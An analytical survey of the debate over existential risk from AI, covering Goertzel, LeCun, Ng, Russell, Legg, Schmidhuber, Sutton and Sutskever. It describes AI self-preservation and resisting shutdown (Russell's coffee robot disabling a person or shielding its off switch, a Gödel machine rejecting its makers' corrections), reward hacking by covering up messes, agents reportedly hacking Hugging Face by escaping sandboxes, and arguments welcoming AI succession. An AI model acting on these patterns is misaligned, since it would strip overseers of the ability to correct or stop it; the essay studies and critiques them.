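His argument and Gowers's can both be measured in lives. Suppose AGI would prevent 30 million deaths a year, roughly half the world's total. With a population of 8 billion, a year's delay would then be justified if it lowered the risk of extinction by at least about 0.4 percentage points. A reduction of 0.1 points would justify a delay of about three months. Bostrom also counts future generations, who will outnumber the living if humanity survives for long, so on his values a much smaller reduction would be enough. Goertzel acknowledged that the date of AGI might matter little from humanity's point of view, but he thought it fairly likely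 that he would still be alive to benefit from it in 2030 and much less certain that he would be in 2300.

Goertzel's stronger reply in the same terms was that delaying AGI might raise the risk of extinction. Engineered pathogens and other new weapons could also kill everyone, and an AGI might help to stop them. He put the odds of AGI killing everybody at "not that high" and the odds of it saving people from terrorists with advanced weapons at "pretty high". He said these were his intuitions, and he offered no more evidence for them than he had found for the claims in Bostrom's book.

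### Secret development by a small group

Goertzel's sharpest criticism was political. Bostrom had written that an international project to build safe superintelligence would have to be tightly controlled, and that its scientists might have to live in isolation, with a single vetted channel to the outside world. He added that all of humanity could in principle sponsor a project that employed "only a single scientist". Goertzel thought this reflected a belief he had often encountered around the Singularity Institute, that only a small group of exceptionally rational people could be trusted with AGI. He quoted the Ethiopian writer Hruy Tsegaye, who called the plan "the highway to tyranny" and asked who would control the few.

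Bostrom mentioned the single scientist to explain that a project can have many sponsors without having many researchers. Goertzel treated this as something Bostrom was advocating, even though Bostrom wrote "in principle", a phrase that Goertzel had refused to take as a forecast elsewhere. The passage about isolation is closer to a recommendation, and Tsegaye's question is a serious objection to it.

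OpenCog follows the opposite policy and lets anyone read and change its code. Goertzel thought the insight of the whole world would do more good than the occasional malicious copy would do harm, because criminals and dictators would move more slowly than ordinary developers. The risk of an accident, however, grows with the number of groups. If each of 50 independent groups has a 1 per cent chance of making a catastrophic mistake, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 39 per cent. Open development is safer only if the other groups' machines can contain the one that goes wrong. Goertzel guessed that a balanced field of many AGIs would prevent disasters better than a single one, but he called the question open to debate.

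### From 2025 to 2026

In his 2025 reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, Goertzel wrote that his answer was essentially the same. He expected human-level AGI in about 2029, possibly a little sooner, but not from larger language models alone. His teams were building Hyperon, an AGI system that he said they were designing for self-understanding, reflection and moral agency. He wanted thousands or millions of people to help govern such systems.

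Goertzel became more willing over time to say that intelligence brings good values with it. In 2010 he thought greater intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other minds, but he was no more certain of this than of the opposite. In 2025 he argued that mammals are generally more intelligent and more compassionate than reptiles, and that humans extend their compassion further than most other mammals do. In May 2026 he told the podcaster Liron Shapira that a superintelligence might well, with high probability, converge on compassionate values "even if it starts off kind of nasty", according to the transcript Shapira published.

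The comparison between animals is weak evidence, because mammals also feed and protect their young, which could explain their warmth regardless of their general intelligence. Goertzel also cited language models, whose behaviour developers can influence through training, as a sign that values and intelligence are linked. Such training shows that people can teach a machine values, but if it can change a model's values while leaving its abilities much the same, then values and intelligence are separable, as Bostrom had claimed.

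In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called on the leading companies to slow down. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, still considered Yudkowsky's thesis "extremely incorrect", but he found much of what the companies' leaders and researchers were saying reasonable. He agreed that the risks were real and that development was proceeding without adequate care. He also saw self-interest in their worry, and the same elitism he had found in Bostrom. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, another 2026 post, he criticised the comparison between AI and nuclear arms control. He argued that nuclear weapons don't make a country richer, whereas an AI pause would require poorer countries to give up economic gains as well as military power.

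By this time Goertzel himself was describing how disaster could come about. He now held that a system becomes evil when its drive to preserve itself or its drive to transform itself gets out of balance, usually because it is struggling with others over limited resources. He applied this to companies, nations and groups that combine people with AI. In 2025 he had already warned that mass unemployment, terrorism and repression could create an environment for early AGI's development that "virtually guarantees poor outcomes".

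## Interviews with deep-learning sceptics: Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng

Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng could argue that the danger was too remote to matter, which Goertzel could not. In 2014 LeCun ran Facebook's AI laboratory. Ng had founded Google Brain, whose network learned by itself to recognise cats in videos, and had become chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. From 2014 to 2017 both men gave their views mostly in answer to questions. They made three claims, which press reports often failed to distinguish.

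- Human-level AI is a long way off.
- Progress will be gradual, so people will have time to adapt.
- Machines will have no drive to dominate unless someone builds it in.

Any of these claims could be true without the others. For example, human-level AI might be a century away and still arrive suddenly, or it might arrive next year and have no drive to dominate people.

In May 2015 the writer Ramez Naam collected sceptical opinions in *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?*, written for the economics blog Marginal Revolution. He quoted Oren Etzioni's view that a smart computer will not create its own goals, a colleague's view that computers will not suddenly wake up and turn on people, and Ng's remark that most people he talked to saw no path to consciousness. Only Etzioni was talking about goals, though readers could easily take the three quotations for one shared opinion.

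### LeCun's answers in 2014 and 2015

In February 2014 an interviewer asked LeCun whether AI would reach the Singularity, the point at which the futurist Ray Kurzweil expects machine intelligence to transform civilisation. LeCun replied that intelligent machines were "clearly a matter of time" (Piatetsky 2014, *Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun*). On 15 May (FastML, *Yann LeCun's answers from the Reddit AMA*) he took questions on Reddit, where one user asked about Yudkowsky's work on "Friendly AI", meaning AI that reliably wants what is good for people. LeCun said machines intelligent enough to pose an existential risk were still very far away, so there was time to think. He added that people had to take the problem very seriously, as they had with biotechnology and nuclear technology.

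When another user asked about his hopes and fears, LeCun said AI would not arrive suddenly, and that its arrival would be no more disruptive than that of indoor plumbing, vaccines or air travel. The comparison with plumbing is hard to reconcile with his comparison with nuclear technology. But two months before Bostrom's book came out, he was already saying that human-level AI was remote and that progress would be gradual. Neither user had asked about killer robots, and he did not mention a drive to dominate in these answers.

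Interviewers' questions changed after Musk, Hawking and Gates had spoken. Early in 2015, Erik Sofge asked LeCun whether companies were actively keeping AI from running amok, for Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015). LeCun distinguished intelligence from autonomy, and called Musk's comparison of AI with nuclear weapons "exaggerated, but also misinterpreted". Sofge concluded that the common thread in the researchers' replies was time. That summary leaves out LeCun's distinction, which would matter even if human-level AI were close. Sofge's choice of researchers later became part of a wider quarrel about selective reporting.

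LeCun also told Sofge that some people wondered what would stop a benevolent superintelligence from reprogramming itself and removing its safeguards. Most of these people, he said, were not AI researchers or even computer scientists. This describes the people asking but doesn't answer their question, which he could have done using Bostrom's own argument. A machine whose goal is to keep people safe has a reason to preserve that goal. The worry applies better to safeguards that are separate from the machine's goals and interfere with them.

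In an IEEE Spectrum interview with Lee Gomes that year, LeCun explained why he doubted endless exponential progress. *Brains, real and metaphorical*, a Rough Type blog post with extracts from the interview, quotes him as saying that the first part of a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, looks a lot like an exponential. On the standard S-curve, a quantity that has reached 10 per cent of its ceiling is only 10 per cent below the exponential that matches its early growth. Nobody could tell the two apart from rough data, so nobody can tell from the early part of the curve how high the ceiling is. Bostrom's argument would still hold if progress in AI levelled off, as LeCun expected, but did so far above human ability, which it could.

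Gomes had noticed that researchers were much ruder about the Singularity in private than in public, and asked whether they were being careful because powerful people in Silicon Valley believed in it. LeCun answered that researchers have to sound optimistic without overselling, and owe honesty to funders, employers and the public. He disliked hype because it made life harder for serious scientists. A researcher with these concerns has reason to play down all dramatic forecasts, including frightening ones, though this doesn't make the researcher wrong.

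### Overpopulation on Mars

Ng made his comparison with Mars in a February 2015 interview for the news site Fusion, now available on Splinter as *The case against killer robots*. The reporter began with Musk and Hawking. Ng said he saw no realistic path from the software he worked on to software that would "turn evil". The reporter then asked him whether, projecting progress forward, there would be sentient AI in 40 years. Ng replied that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms, and the reporter pointed out that this didn't answer the question.

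Ng pointed out that translation systems had been trained on almost all the texts that existed in both English and Chinese, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, and still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of them. He inferred that people learn by a very different method. This was a good reason to think that machines learned inefficiently, but an inefficient system can still overtake people if engineers can give it enough data and computing power.

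Ng made his comparison with Mars only after this. Perhaps hundreds of years from now, he said, a colony there will be overcrowded and polluted, and people will be dying. If someone asked how he could not care about them, he would answer that it is "just not productive to work on that right now". He said evil AI might likewise be hundreds or thousands of years away, and he did not know how to work on it productively. He was more worried about machines taking jobs.

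In its original setting, the comparison explained how Ng chose to spend his time. When safety research should start depends on how long the research will take and when the machines will arrive. If the research takes 30 years and the machines are 200 years away, Ng was right to wait. If they are 25 years away, he should have started five years earlier. He gave a very rough figure for when the machines would arrive and none for how long the research would take.

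The comparison also assumes, without argument, that progress will be gradual. A colony on Mars would fill up slowly and the colonists could track its population every year, but Bostrom's treacherous turn would give much less warning.

The subject of Ng's line changed as he repeated it. Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* that Ng applied it to "killer robots" at a San Francisco conference in March 2016. In a written answer on Quora, which HuffPost republished, Ng applied it to "AI evil superintelligence". In November 2017, Blumenthal, Parasiliti and Wyne (2017), in *AI's Promise and Risks*, contrasted it with an open letter in which 116 technology leaders had asked the United Nations to ban lethal autonomous weapons. A remark about distant superintelligence does not answer that letter, because a drone that picks its own targets does not have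 to be superintelligent or evil.

In *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, a LessWrong thread from March 2015 (UFAI stands for unfriendly AI), one reader separated three questions that had been muddled together: whether superintelligence is imminent, whether the Hollywood story is realistic, and whether intelligence and goals are independent. Ng had rejected the first two ideas, the reader wrote, but his view of the third, the orthogonality thesis, was unclear. Another reader defended Ng, arguing that he had only said he didn't know how to work on the problem productively, which was a fair thing to say even after studying it. But when Ng shared the interview, he said he hoped that people could "finally lay that argument to rest", which is a stronger claim than that he had better things to do.

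### A car without brakes and a hedge fund

In February 2016 LeCun wrote on Facebook that a robot takeover was extremely unlikely and at least a few decades away. He put the whole post between tags that marked it as not really serious. He said a takeover would require many stupid engineering mistakes at once, like building a car with no brakes and a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody can turn off. If someone did build a malevolent AGI, he wrote, others could build a narrow AI whose only purpose was to destroy it. The narrow AI would win because it would spend all its computing power on that task, while the AGI would also have to take over the world.

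Muehlhauser (2016), in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, answered everything except the plan. He agreed with the timeline of decades and said that he and Bostrom had been saying the same all along, but he said he knew of nobody who was worried about malevolence. He quoted Stuart Russell, who had described the danger in terms of optimisation. If the state of the world depends on *n* variables and a machine's objective counts only *k* of them, the machine will often push the others to extreme values, because it will give up any amount of something that doesn't count for a small gain in something that does. For example, a machine that runs a dam and whose objective counts only the electricity produced may let the river below run dry. Muehlhauser had by then written so many of these replies that he kept an index, *Replies to people who argue against worrying about long-term AI safety risks today*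 (2015), which listed his answers to Ng and LeCun under the same two labels, "timelines" and "malevolence confusion".

LeCun also argued from the competence of engineers. In a question session on Quora, he said that an existential threat from AI was not impossible, but "we would have to be very stupid to let that happen", as City AM's *Phew! Facebook’s AI chief says intelligent machines are not a threat* reported. This argument applies to badly chosen objectives as well as to malevolent machines. In April 2017 he still thought human-level AI was decades away, according to Castellanos's *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away* (2017).

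LeCun gave his most informative answer of the period in a 2017 interview, Axios' *Facebook's Yann LeCun*. He had just told an audience not to worry about machines with human failings such as greed. The reporter asked about a hedge-fund program with no such failings that maximises its returns by buying a great deal of food and then destroying the rest of the world's supply, an example of perverse instantiation. LeCun replied that society already has rules to keep profit-seeking companies in check and would have them for AI. He did not say that a machine would know not to do this. He added that learning to build safe AI would take time, as it took time to learn to build aeroplanes that don't crash.

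He was relying on people's ability to stop the machine, which is the last step of Bostrom's argument. Laws restrain companies because courts can fine them and police can arrest their directors. Laws would restrain the hedge-fund program only as long as somebody could shut it down. Engineers also learned to build safe aeroplanes partly by studying crashes, which was possible because each crash left other people alive to study it.

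### Evolution and the drive to dominate

LeCun defended his third claim in full in September 2019, when he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador published *Don't Fear the Terminator* on a Scientific American blog. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills "in pursuit of a goal", and argue that the goal itself comes from somewhere else. In animals, natural selection supplied it by building the urge to survive and reproduce into the nervous systems of even the simplest organisms. Intelligence, they write, "does not generate the drive for domination, any more than horns do". People tend to assume that the two go together because human ancestors were often violent primates who used their intelligence to gain social rank and so to leave more offspring.

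Zador and LeCun argued that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence, and cited two other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Female orangutans don't seek dominance either, though males sometimes fight over them. Zador and LeCun also argued that AI systems never needed to evolve a survival instinct, because they didn't go through natural selection, and that people can give them whatever goals they like. They were more worried about autonomous weapons, lost jobs, inequality and risks that nobody had thought of yet.

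The comparison between the sexes is good evidence, since male and female elephants differ far more in their wish to dominate than in their intelligence. It counts against the view that a clever machine will want power just because it is clever, but neither Russell nor Bostrom held that view. In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, also in Scientific American, Russell called Hollywood's theory of spontaneously evil machines "just silly". The elephants also fit Bostrom's account of why agents compete, because the males fight when winning gets them something they want.

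Zador and LeCun define intelligence by the pursuit of goals, so they cannot say that their machine would have no goal at all, as Hawkins could of a machine neocortex. The argument from instrumental convergence can therefore be made about their machine. The essay does not discuss that argument, but readers raised it as soon as LeCun linked to the essay on Facebook.

### Russell's coffee robot

Russell replied with a small Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions step by step to collect reward. In his model, a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person nearby has some chance, however small, of switching it off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The plan that earns the most reward includes pressing the button. Russell stressed that he had put no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct into the model.

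Suppose, with invented numbers, that coffee is worth 1 and the person has a 1 per cent chance of switching the robot off. Leaving the person alone is worth 0.99 and pressing the button is worth 1, so the robot presses it. Zador objected that attacking people is risky because they fight back. If people would stop the robot after 5 per cent of attacks, pressing the button is worth only 0.95 and the robot leaves the person alone. This protects people only until the robot is strong enough to cut that risk below 1 per cent, when pressing the button becomes the better plan again.

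Yoshua Bengio, the moderator, asked LeCun to respond. LeCun gave five responses, which the French site Parlons Futur has republished with other parts of the exchange.

1. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no more reason to preserve itself, and people can turn it off.
2. People would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards.
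3. Competent engineers would make sure that they could add to the objective when the machine did something unforeseen.
4. Even a superintelligent machine has a body or hardware that people can attack, just as a virus with no intelligence can kill a person.
5. A second machine, built only to neutralise the first, would always win if it had similar computing power.

LeCun was right that a safeguard can fix the toy model. If harming a person carries a penalty of 10, pressing the button scores −9, so the robot won't do it. But it could still lock the kitchen door or cut the wire to its own switch, and those plans score 1 unless the designers thought to penalise them too. Zador himself suggested that a very powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch instead of killing anyone. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he was trying to avoid.

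The reply about delivered coffee works for a single cup but not for a standing order. People can add new terms later only if the machine lets them, and Byrnes's robot, which muted its microphone to avoid hearing a new order, shows why it might not. In 2016 LeCun had marked the plan for a second machine as a joke, but in 2019 he listed it with the rest. A chess program beats a general thinker because the rules of chess never change, but a machine defending people against an AGI would have no fixed rules and would have to anticipate anything the AGI might try.

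LeCun said that Facebook, his employer, had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier because of the side effects. Russell replied that this proved his point, because intelligent people had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions. LeCun found the story unremarkable, since people had seen the problem and corrected it. Both descriptions are accurate, but the two men disagreed about whether people would have the same chance to correct a much more capable system.

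In this exchange, LeCun conceded that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, that designing good objectives is hard, and that there would be mistakes. He therefore wanted objectives that people could update quickly and partly train, as parents train children. Earlier that year, on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he had agreed that a machine with an unconstrained objective would do damaging things. He also granted that a machine's goal can give it subgoals such as self-preservation. But he thought these would be much weaker than the objectives engineers built in, and asked why orangutans don't dominate one another if subgoals are so strong. Orangutans live mostly alone and have little to gain from ruling others, so their behaviour doesn't settle how a machine would act when people stood in its way.

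LeCun denied that people were likely to build an existential threat by accident, and wrote that such threats "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell's counterexample was climate change, which nobody designed. LeCun also denied that the problem was urgent. He said that engineers trained existing systems in advance, and that the systems then ran without reference to any objective. Until someone had the beginnings of a design for an autonomous machine, he said, the debate was like arguing about the sex of angels.

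Bengio pressed LeCun on machines clever enough to defeat their makers' attempts to set good objectives. LeCun said people could build equally clever machines to set the objectives, much as one network learns to judge the output of another in a generative adversarial network. Bengio, whose group had introduced those networks, replied that the judge tends to be biased. If the judge stays fixed, the other network eventually produces only the narrow kind of output that fools it. LeCun's solution would need a judge that keeps improving and that people can check independently.

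### LeCun's own design

In 2022 LeCun supplied the missing design in a position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. Its machine has a world model that predicts the states *s₁, s₂, …, s_T* that would follow from a sequence of actions. It then looks for the sequence with the lowest total cost,

Σ [ *I*(*s_t*) + *C*(*s_t*) ].

*I* is an intrinsic cost, which engineers hardwire and the machine cannot change by learning. *C* is a trainable critic, which learns to estimate future costs. Engineers could write safeguards into *I*, such as a large cost for moving a robot arm quickly near people.

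This design is a utility maximiser, since minimising a cost is the same as maximising a score with the sign reversed. Loosemore had said that people who build real systems would never use such a design. It has an advantage over a network that has only learned from examples, because engineers can read the hardwired terms and the machine has to take them into account in every plan. But someone still has to write terms that detect harm in the machine's predictions, and Russell's dispute with LeCun was about how likely the people writing them are to leave something out.

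LeCun does not expect large language models to lead to AGI. TechSpot reported him as saying that they are not as smart as a house cat and that people mistake fluency for intelligence. He still expects machines to surpass people. In an interview republished in AIPressRoom's *How Not to Be Stupid About AI, With Yann LeCun*, he said this could take years or centuries, and that working with AI assistants would then be like having a staff of very smart people. In 2023 he told the BBC that the idea of an AI takeover was "a projection of human nature on machines", according to Digital Trends.

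### LeCun and Ng in 2026

LeCun has since left Meta, Facebook's parent company, and founded AMI Labs, which is working on AI that understands the physical world. He remains a professor at New York University, according to the biography published with *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). In May 2026 he called fears of extinction "extremely destructive" and said they were harming teenagers' mental health (Axios, *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*, 2026).

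By October LeCun had "zero concerns" about a series of incidents with rogue AI agents, he told Forlini (2026) in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. In July, OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without a person telling them to. LeCun said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents, and called such incidents totally preventable. He also called Anthropic's Dario Amodei "completely deluded".

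His explanation fits his view that machines have no drive of their own to dominate. It also fits Russell's view, because the coffee robot also does exactly what its makers asked. But it weakens the reassurance he gave on Quora that people would have to be very stupid to let AI become a threat. He now thinks some of the world's leading AI companies lack a basic understanding of computer security. The hacking was far from a takeover, but it shows that capable engineers make the kind of mistake he had expected them to avoid.

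Later that month, in Seoul, LeCun dismissed an AI takeover as science fiction and argued against slowing development (Park, 2026, *Yann LeCun: “AI Rule over Humanity Is Science Fiction”*). He said AI was not smart enough to control humanity and, outside mathematics and software development, only reproduced what people already knew. Those exceptions matter because an intelligence explosion would depend heavily on both. He also said that a superhuman system could not suddenly appear and rule people, because AI advances gradually in many fields. He added that developing AI is safer than building jets, given proper standards.

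LeCun therefore still makes much the same claims about gradual progress and drives as he did before 2020, but he now claims less about how far away human-level AI is. In 2017 he said it was decades away, while in Seoul he spoke only about the limits of present systems.

Ng's position has changed in a different way. According to Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, Ng said in September 2026 that warnings of extinction were science fiction and a public-relations wave meant to shape regulation, as he had told a US Senate forum in 2023. "Science fiction" could mean that the danger is remote, as he argued in 2015, or that it is impossible. The public-relations remark concerns the motives of the people giving the warnings. Large companies may well gain from rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, but that can't explain where the warnings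 came from, because I. J. Good was writing about extermination in 1959, when there was no AI industry to regulate.

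## Neural-network and reinforcement-learning researchers who accepted the danger early

Some early warnings came from inside the field that LeCun and Ng seemed to speak for. In June 2008, six years before Bostrom's book, Shane Legg defended a doctoral thesis at USI in Lugano about machines far more intelligent than people. The university's notice of the defense, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), lists Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, as co-advisor. Legg later founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. By 2015 Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, and Ilya Sutskever, one of Hinton's former students, were also taking the subject seriously, though they disagreed about what to do.

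### Legg: build it, and prepare

Legg's thesis was about AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent devised by his supervisor, Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could describe, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build it, because it would need unlimited computing power. But Legg and Hutter used the same ingredients to write their definition of intelligence, which Weinbaum and Veitas later criticised, as a formula for any agent π:

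Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

The sum runs over environments μ. V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes that environment. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe than another therefore counts about a thousandth as much.

The formula does not take into account whether the rewards are worth having. An agent with a high score could serve almost any goal, which is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, so Legg had no reason to expect good values to come with intelligence. He wrote that if anything ever approached absolute power, "a super intelligent machine would come close". He argued that nobody could be sure every route to such a machine would fail, though he did not argue that one was likely. He also argued that engineers raise ethical questions much faster than societies settle them.

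One of the routes to AI that Legg discussed was Hawkins's. Legg took seriously the evidence that a single learning mechanism operates across the whole neocortex, and he thought much of the rest of the brain was irrelevant to AI. He agreed with much of Hawkins's neuroscience but still thought the result could be dangerous.

In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, Legg, who had by then co-founded a company that aimed to build AGI, called AI his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second. Asked about badly made AI, he put the chance of human extinction within about a year of human-level AI at maybe 5 per cent, maybe 50, and said nobody had a good estimate. He doubted that anyone could make an AGI provably safe before knowing how it would work. A reader objected that people can study possible designs without building them. Legg also feared an arms race if companies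 or governments began to panic in secret.

According to a 2023 TIME profile, he shared his worries about AGI in job interviews, discussing how soon it might arrive and what it might do, partly to see how candidates reacted. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, said that talking to him had made her worry about her children's future.

Legg has led DeepMind's technical work on AGI safety. In 2023 he gave a 70 per cent chance that he and others would solve the safety problem by 2028, and a 50 per cent chance that human-level AI would arrive by then. If the two were independent, the chance of human-level AI arriving by 2028 with the safety problem unsolved would be 15 per cent (0.5 × 0.3). Legg is an optimist by the standards of people who worry about AI, but LeCun and Ng would accept only far lower estimates of the danger.

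He told TIME that later work had dealt with many of the difficulties early researchers foresaw, such as getting machines to understand human values. This answers part of Yudkowsky's old argument about smiling faces, but not Bensinger's argument that a machine can understand what people value without being motivated by it.

### Hassabis and the conditions of the sale

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for about $500 million. According to *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a 2015 blog post on Slate Star Codex, one of the founders' conditions was that Google set up an ethics board to look into the risks of AI. They also asked that Google not use their technology for military purposes. The sale came half a year before *Superintelligence* was published, so the founders were not responding to the book or its publicity.

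The military condition restricts how people use a machine. An ethics board could also consider machines that cause harm without anyone misusing them, which was Bostrom's concern. But outsiders could not judge whether this board had the power to stop anything, because Google did not publish its membership.

A company can also withdraw its promises. In February 2025 Google revised its public AI principles and dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons. In a co-written post explaining the new principles, Hassabis argued that democracies should lead in AI.

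Even a condition that Google kept would not have bound its competitors. Hassabis later supported measures meant to apply more widely. In 2023 he, Legg and Sutskever signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In September 2026 Hassabis backed Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown, Axios reported. He was still running one of the laboratories that would have to slow down, and it would fall behind unless the others slowed down too.

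### Schmidhuber: machines that keep their goals and compete

Schmidhuber has said that since the age of about 15 he has wanted to build a scientist cleverer than himself and then retire. His most ambitious design for one is the Gödel machine, which he published in 2003. It is a program that can, in three steps, rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that decides on rewrites.

1. The machine starts with a utility function and a program that searches for mathematical proofs.
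2. The search looks for a proof that some change to the code would raise the expected score, allowing for the time and computing power available.
3. If it finds one, the machine makes the change and carries on from there.

In March 2015, a questioner on Reddit asked Schmidhuber about Stuart Russell's concerns. In his reply, reprinted on Slate Star Codex, Schmidhuber called the concerns reasonable and said that with a Gödel machine, "in the beginning you have a chance of setting it on the 'right' path". The machine evaluates every change by the utility function it has at the time, so it will adopt a new goal only if doing so serves the old one.

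This is the opposite of Goertzel's view that a self-modifying machine would probably drift from the goals people gave it. It also makes the choice of initial goal very important. A Gödel machine programmed to maximise smiles would search for a proof that electrodes produce more smiles than jokes, and it would reject a correction from its makers as it would any other change that lowers its score.

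Schmidhuber did not think careful builders could solve the problem by choosing their machines' goals well, because other people would give their own machines different goals. The machines would compete, and those whose goals best suited the physical world would find a niche. He had been blunter in a 2011 interview, *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, writing that attempts to ensure that only provably friendly AIs exist "seem doomed". Once somebody published a workable recipe, he wrote, users would plug in whatever goals they liked. He added that the survivors would decide in hindsight which values had been good.

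The survivors might well call their own values good, but people who had died out would have no reason to agree. A reader of the interview replied that anyone who found such a recipe should therefore not publish it, and was shocked that Schmidhuber had not concluded the same.

Another reader saw a contradiction, because in the same interview Schmidhuber thought it likely that, within a few decades, a machine could improve itself to far beyond human ability in hours or days. If so, the first machine might win before any competition started. A machine that doubled its ability every day would be about a thousand times as capable as an identical one switched on ten days later, and the ratio would never shrink. For Schmidhuber's mixed population to arise, growth would have to be slower, or rivals would have to start with much more hardware.

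Schmidhuber also proposed making machines curious by rewarding them for learning progress, meaning improvement in their model of the world, in answers collected in FastML's *Juergen Schmidhuber's answers from the Reddit AMA*. In 2018, he said in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Juergen Schmidhuber* that AIs would at first be fascinated by life, then lose interest once they understood it and turn to one another. This fits his proposal, because a machine would get no reward for studying something it could already predict. Curiosity would therefore protect people only until machines understood them, and Schmidhuber offered nothing to protect them afterwards.

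In 2023 he told the Guardian that nobody could stop the rise of AI and that people should not fear it. In remarks on the quotation site organism.earth, he compares the change under way to the origin of life and expects AIs to spread through the galaxy, where humans won't be able to follow. He accepts most of the premises that frighten Bostrom, but he doesn't treat the end of human dominance as a disaster to prevent.

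### Sutton: slaves and adversaries

Sutton discovered temporal-difference learning, in which a machine improves its predictions of future reward by comparing each one with the next. He co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning with Andrew Barto. In January 2015 he spoke at a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. According to Slate Star Codex, he said that machines of human-level intelligence "will not be under our control" and would both compete and cooperate with people. He warned that "if we make superintelligent slaves, then we will have superintelligent adversaries".

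Slaves resist because they want something other than what their owners want. Sutton's warning therefore applies to a machine whose goals differ from its owners' and whose owners rely on force, such as locks and off switches, because those restrictions would obstruct its goals. The warning applies less well to the machine Bostrom hoped for, which would want what people want and so have no reason to rebel. Sutton would have to reply that people can't reliably build that machine or that they shouldn't build it.

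Sutton proposed social, legal, political and cultural mechanisms to make sure things turn out well. Among people, such mechanisms work partly because no individual is strong enough to ignore everybody else. They might also work among many machines of similar strength, and people might benefit from living under the same rules. But if people contributed little to the economy or to enforcing the rules, the machines would have less and less reason to keep protecting them under those rules. Sutton seemed to accept some of this when he said that "inevitably, conventional humans will be less important".

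He has since moved further toward welcoming the change. In a 2023 talk called *AI Succession*, he argued that people should prepare for AI to take over from them, and should not fear it. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that succession was inevitable. His reasons were that no single authority governs the world, that researchers will work out how intelligence functions and go beyond the human level, and that the most intelligent agents tend to gain power and resources over time. This last reason is close to instrumental convergence, which Bostrom offered as grounds for alarm. Barto signed the 2023 statement on extinction, so the two men do not seem to have drawn the same lesson from the textbook they wrote together.

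### Sutskever and OpenAI

Sutskever had helped Hinton build the network whose success at recognising images in 2012 started the deep-learning boom. In December 2015 he left Google to become research director of OpenAI, a new non-profit laboratory whose backers included Musk. OpenAI's founding statement, which Futurism reprinted, gave its goal as advancing AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

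OpenAI's name suggested that it would publish everything, and for a while it largely did. But Sutskever had doubts within weeks. In a January 2016 email to Musk, which OpenAI released eight years later, he considered what would happen if AI improved very fast and safe AI were harder to build than unsafe AI. Publishing everything would then help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware to build unsafe AI, so he concluded that it would make sense to become less open as AI got closer. Goertzel was defending open development against Bostrom at about the same time, and Sutskever's reasoning was nearer to Bostrom's.

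Such secrecy makes the public depend on how the laboratory governs itself. OpenAI's non-profit board was supposed to put humanity's interests first. In November 2023, Sutskever and three other directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Sutskever said he regretted his part in the dismissal, and Altman was back within days. The episode showed that a board with the legal right to remove a chief executive may be unable to enforce that decision. It did not test how the board would respond to a dangerous machine, because the directors had not accused Altman of building something dangerous.

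Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which planned to release no product until it had built a safe superintelligence. By November 2025 he was less sure of that plan. He told Patel that people find very powerful AI hard to imagine, so letting them see it arrive gradually had value.

### The danger restated as accidents

In June 2016 six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which made a version of the risk argument that did not mention taking over the world. The paper defined an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from the poor design of a machine-learning system. It sorted accidents into five problems and illustrated each with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. Legg and Sutskever both gave detailed comments on the paper.

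- **Negative side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because going around it would take longer.
- **Reward hacking:** the robot earns its reward in a way that defeats the purpose, for instance by covering messes up.
- **Scalable oversight:** it should throw away a sweet wrapper and keep a stray phone, but it can't ask people about every object.
- **Safe exploration:** it should experiment with ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop into an electrical socket.
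- **Distributional shift:** methods it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

In the first two problems, the designer has written down the wrong objective. In the third, the designer can recognise good work, but checking it every time is impractical. In the last two, the objective is right, and the trouble comes from how or where the machine learned.

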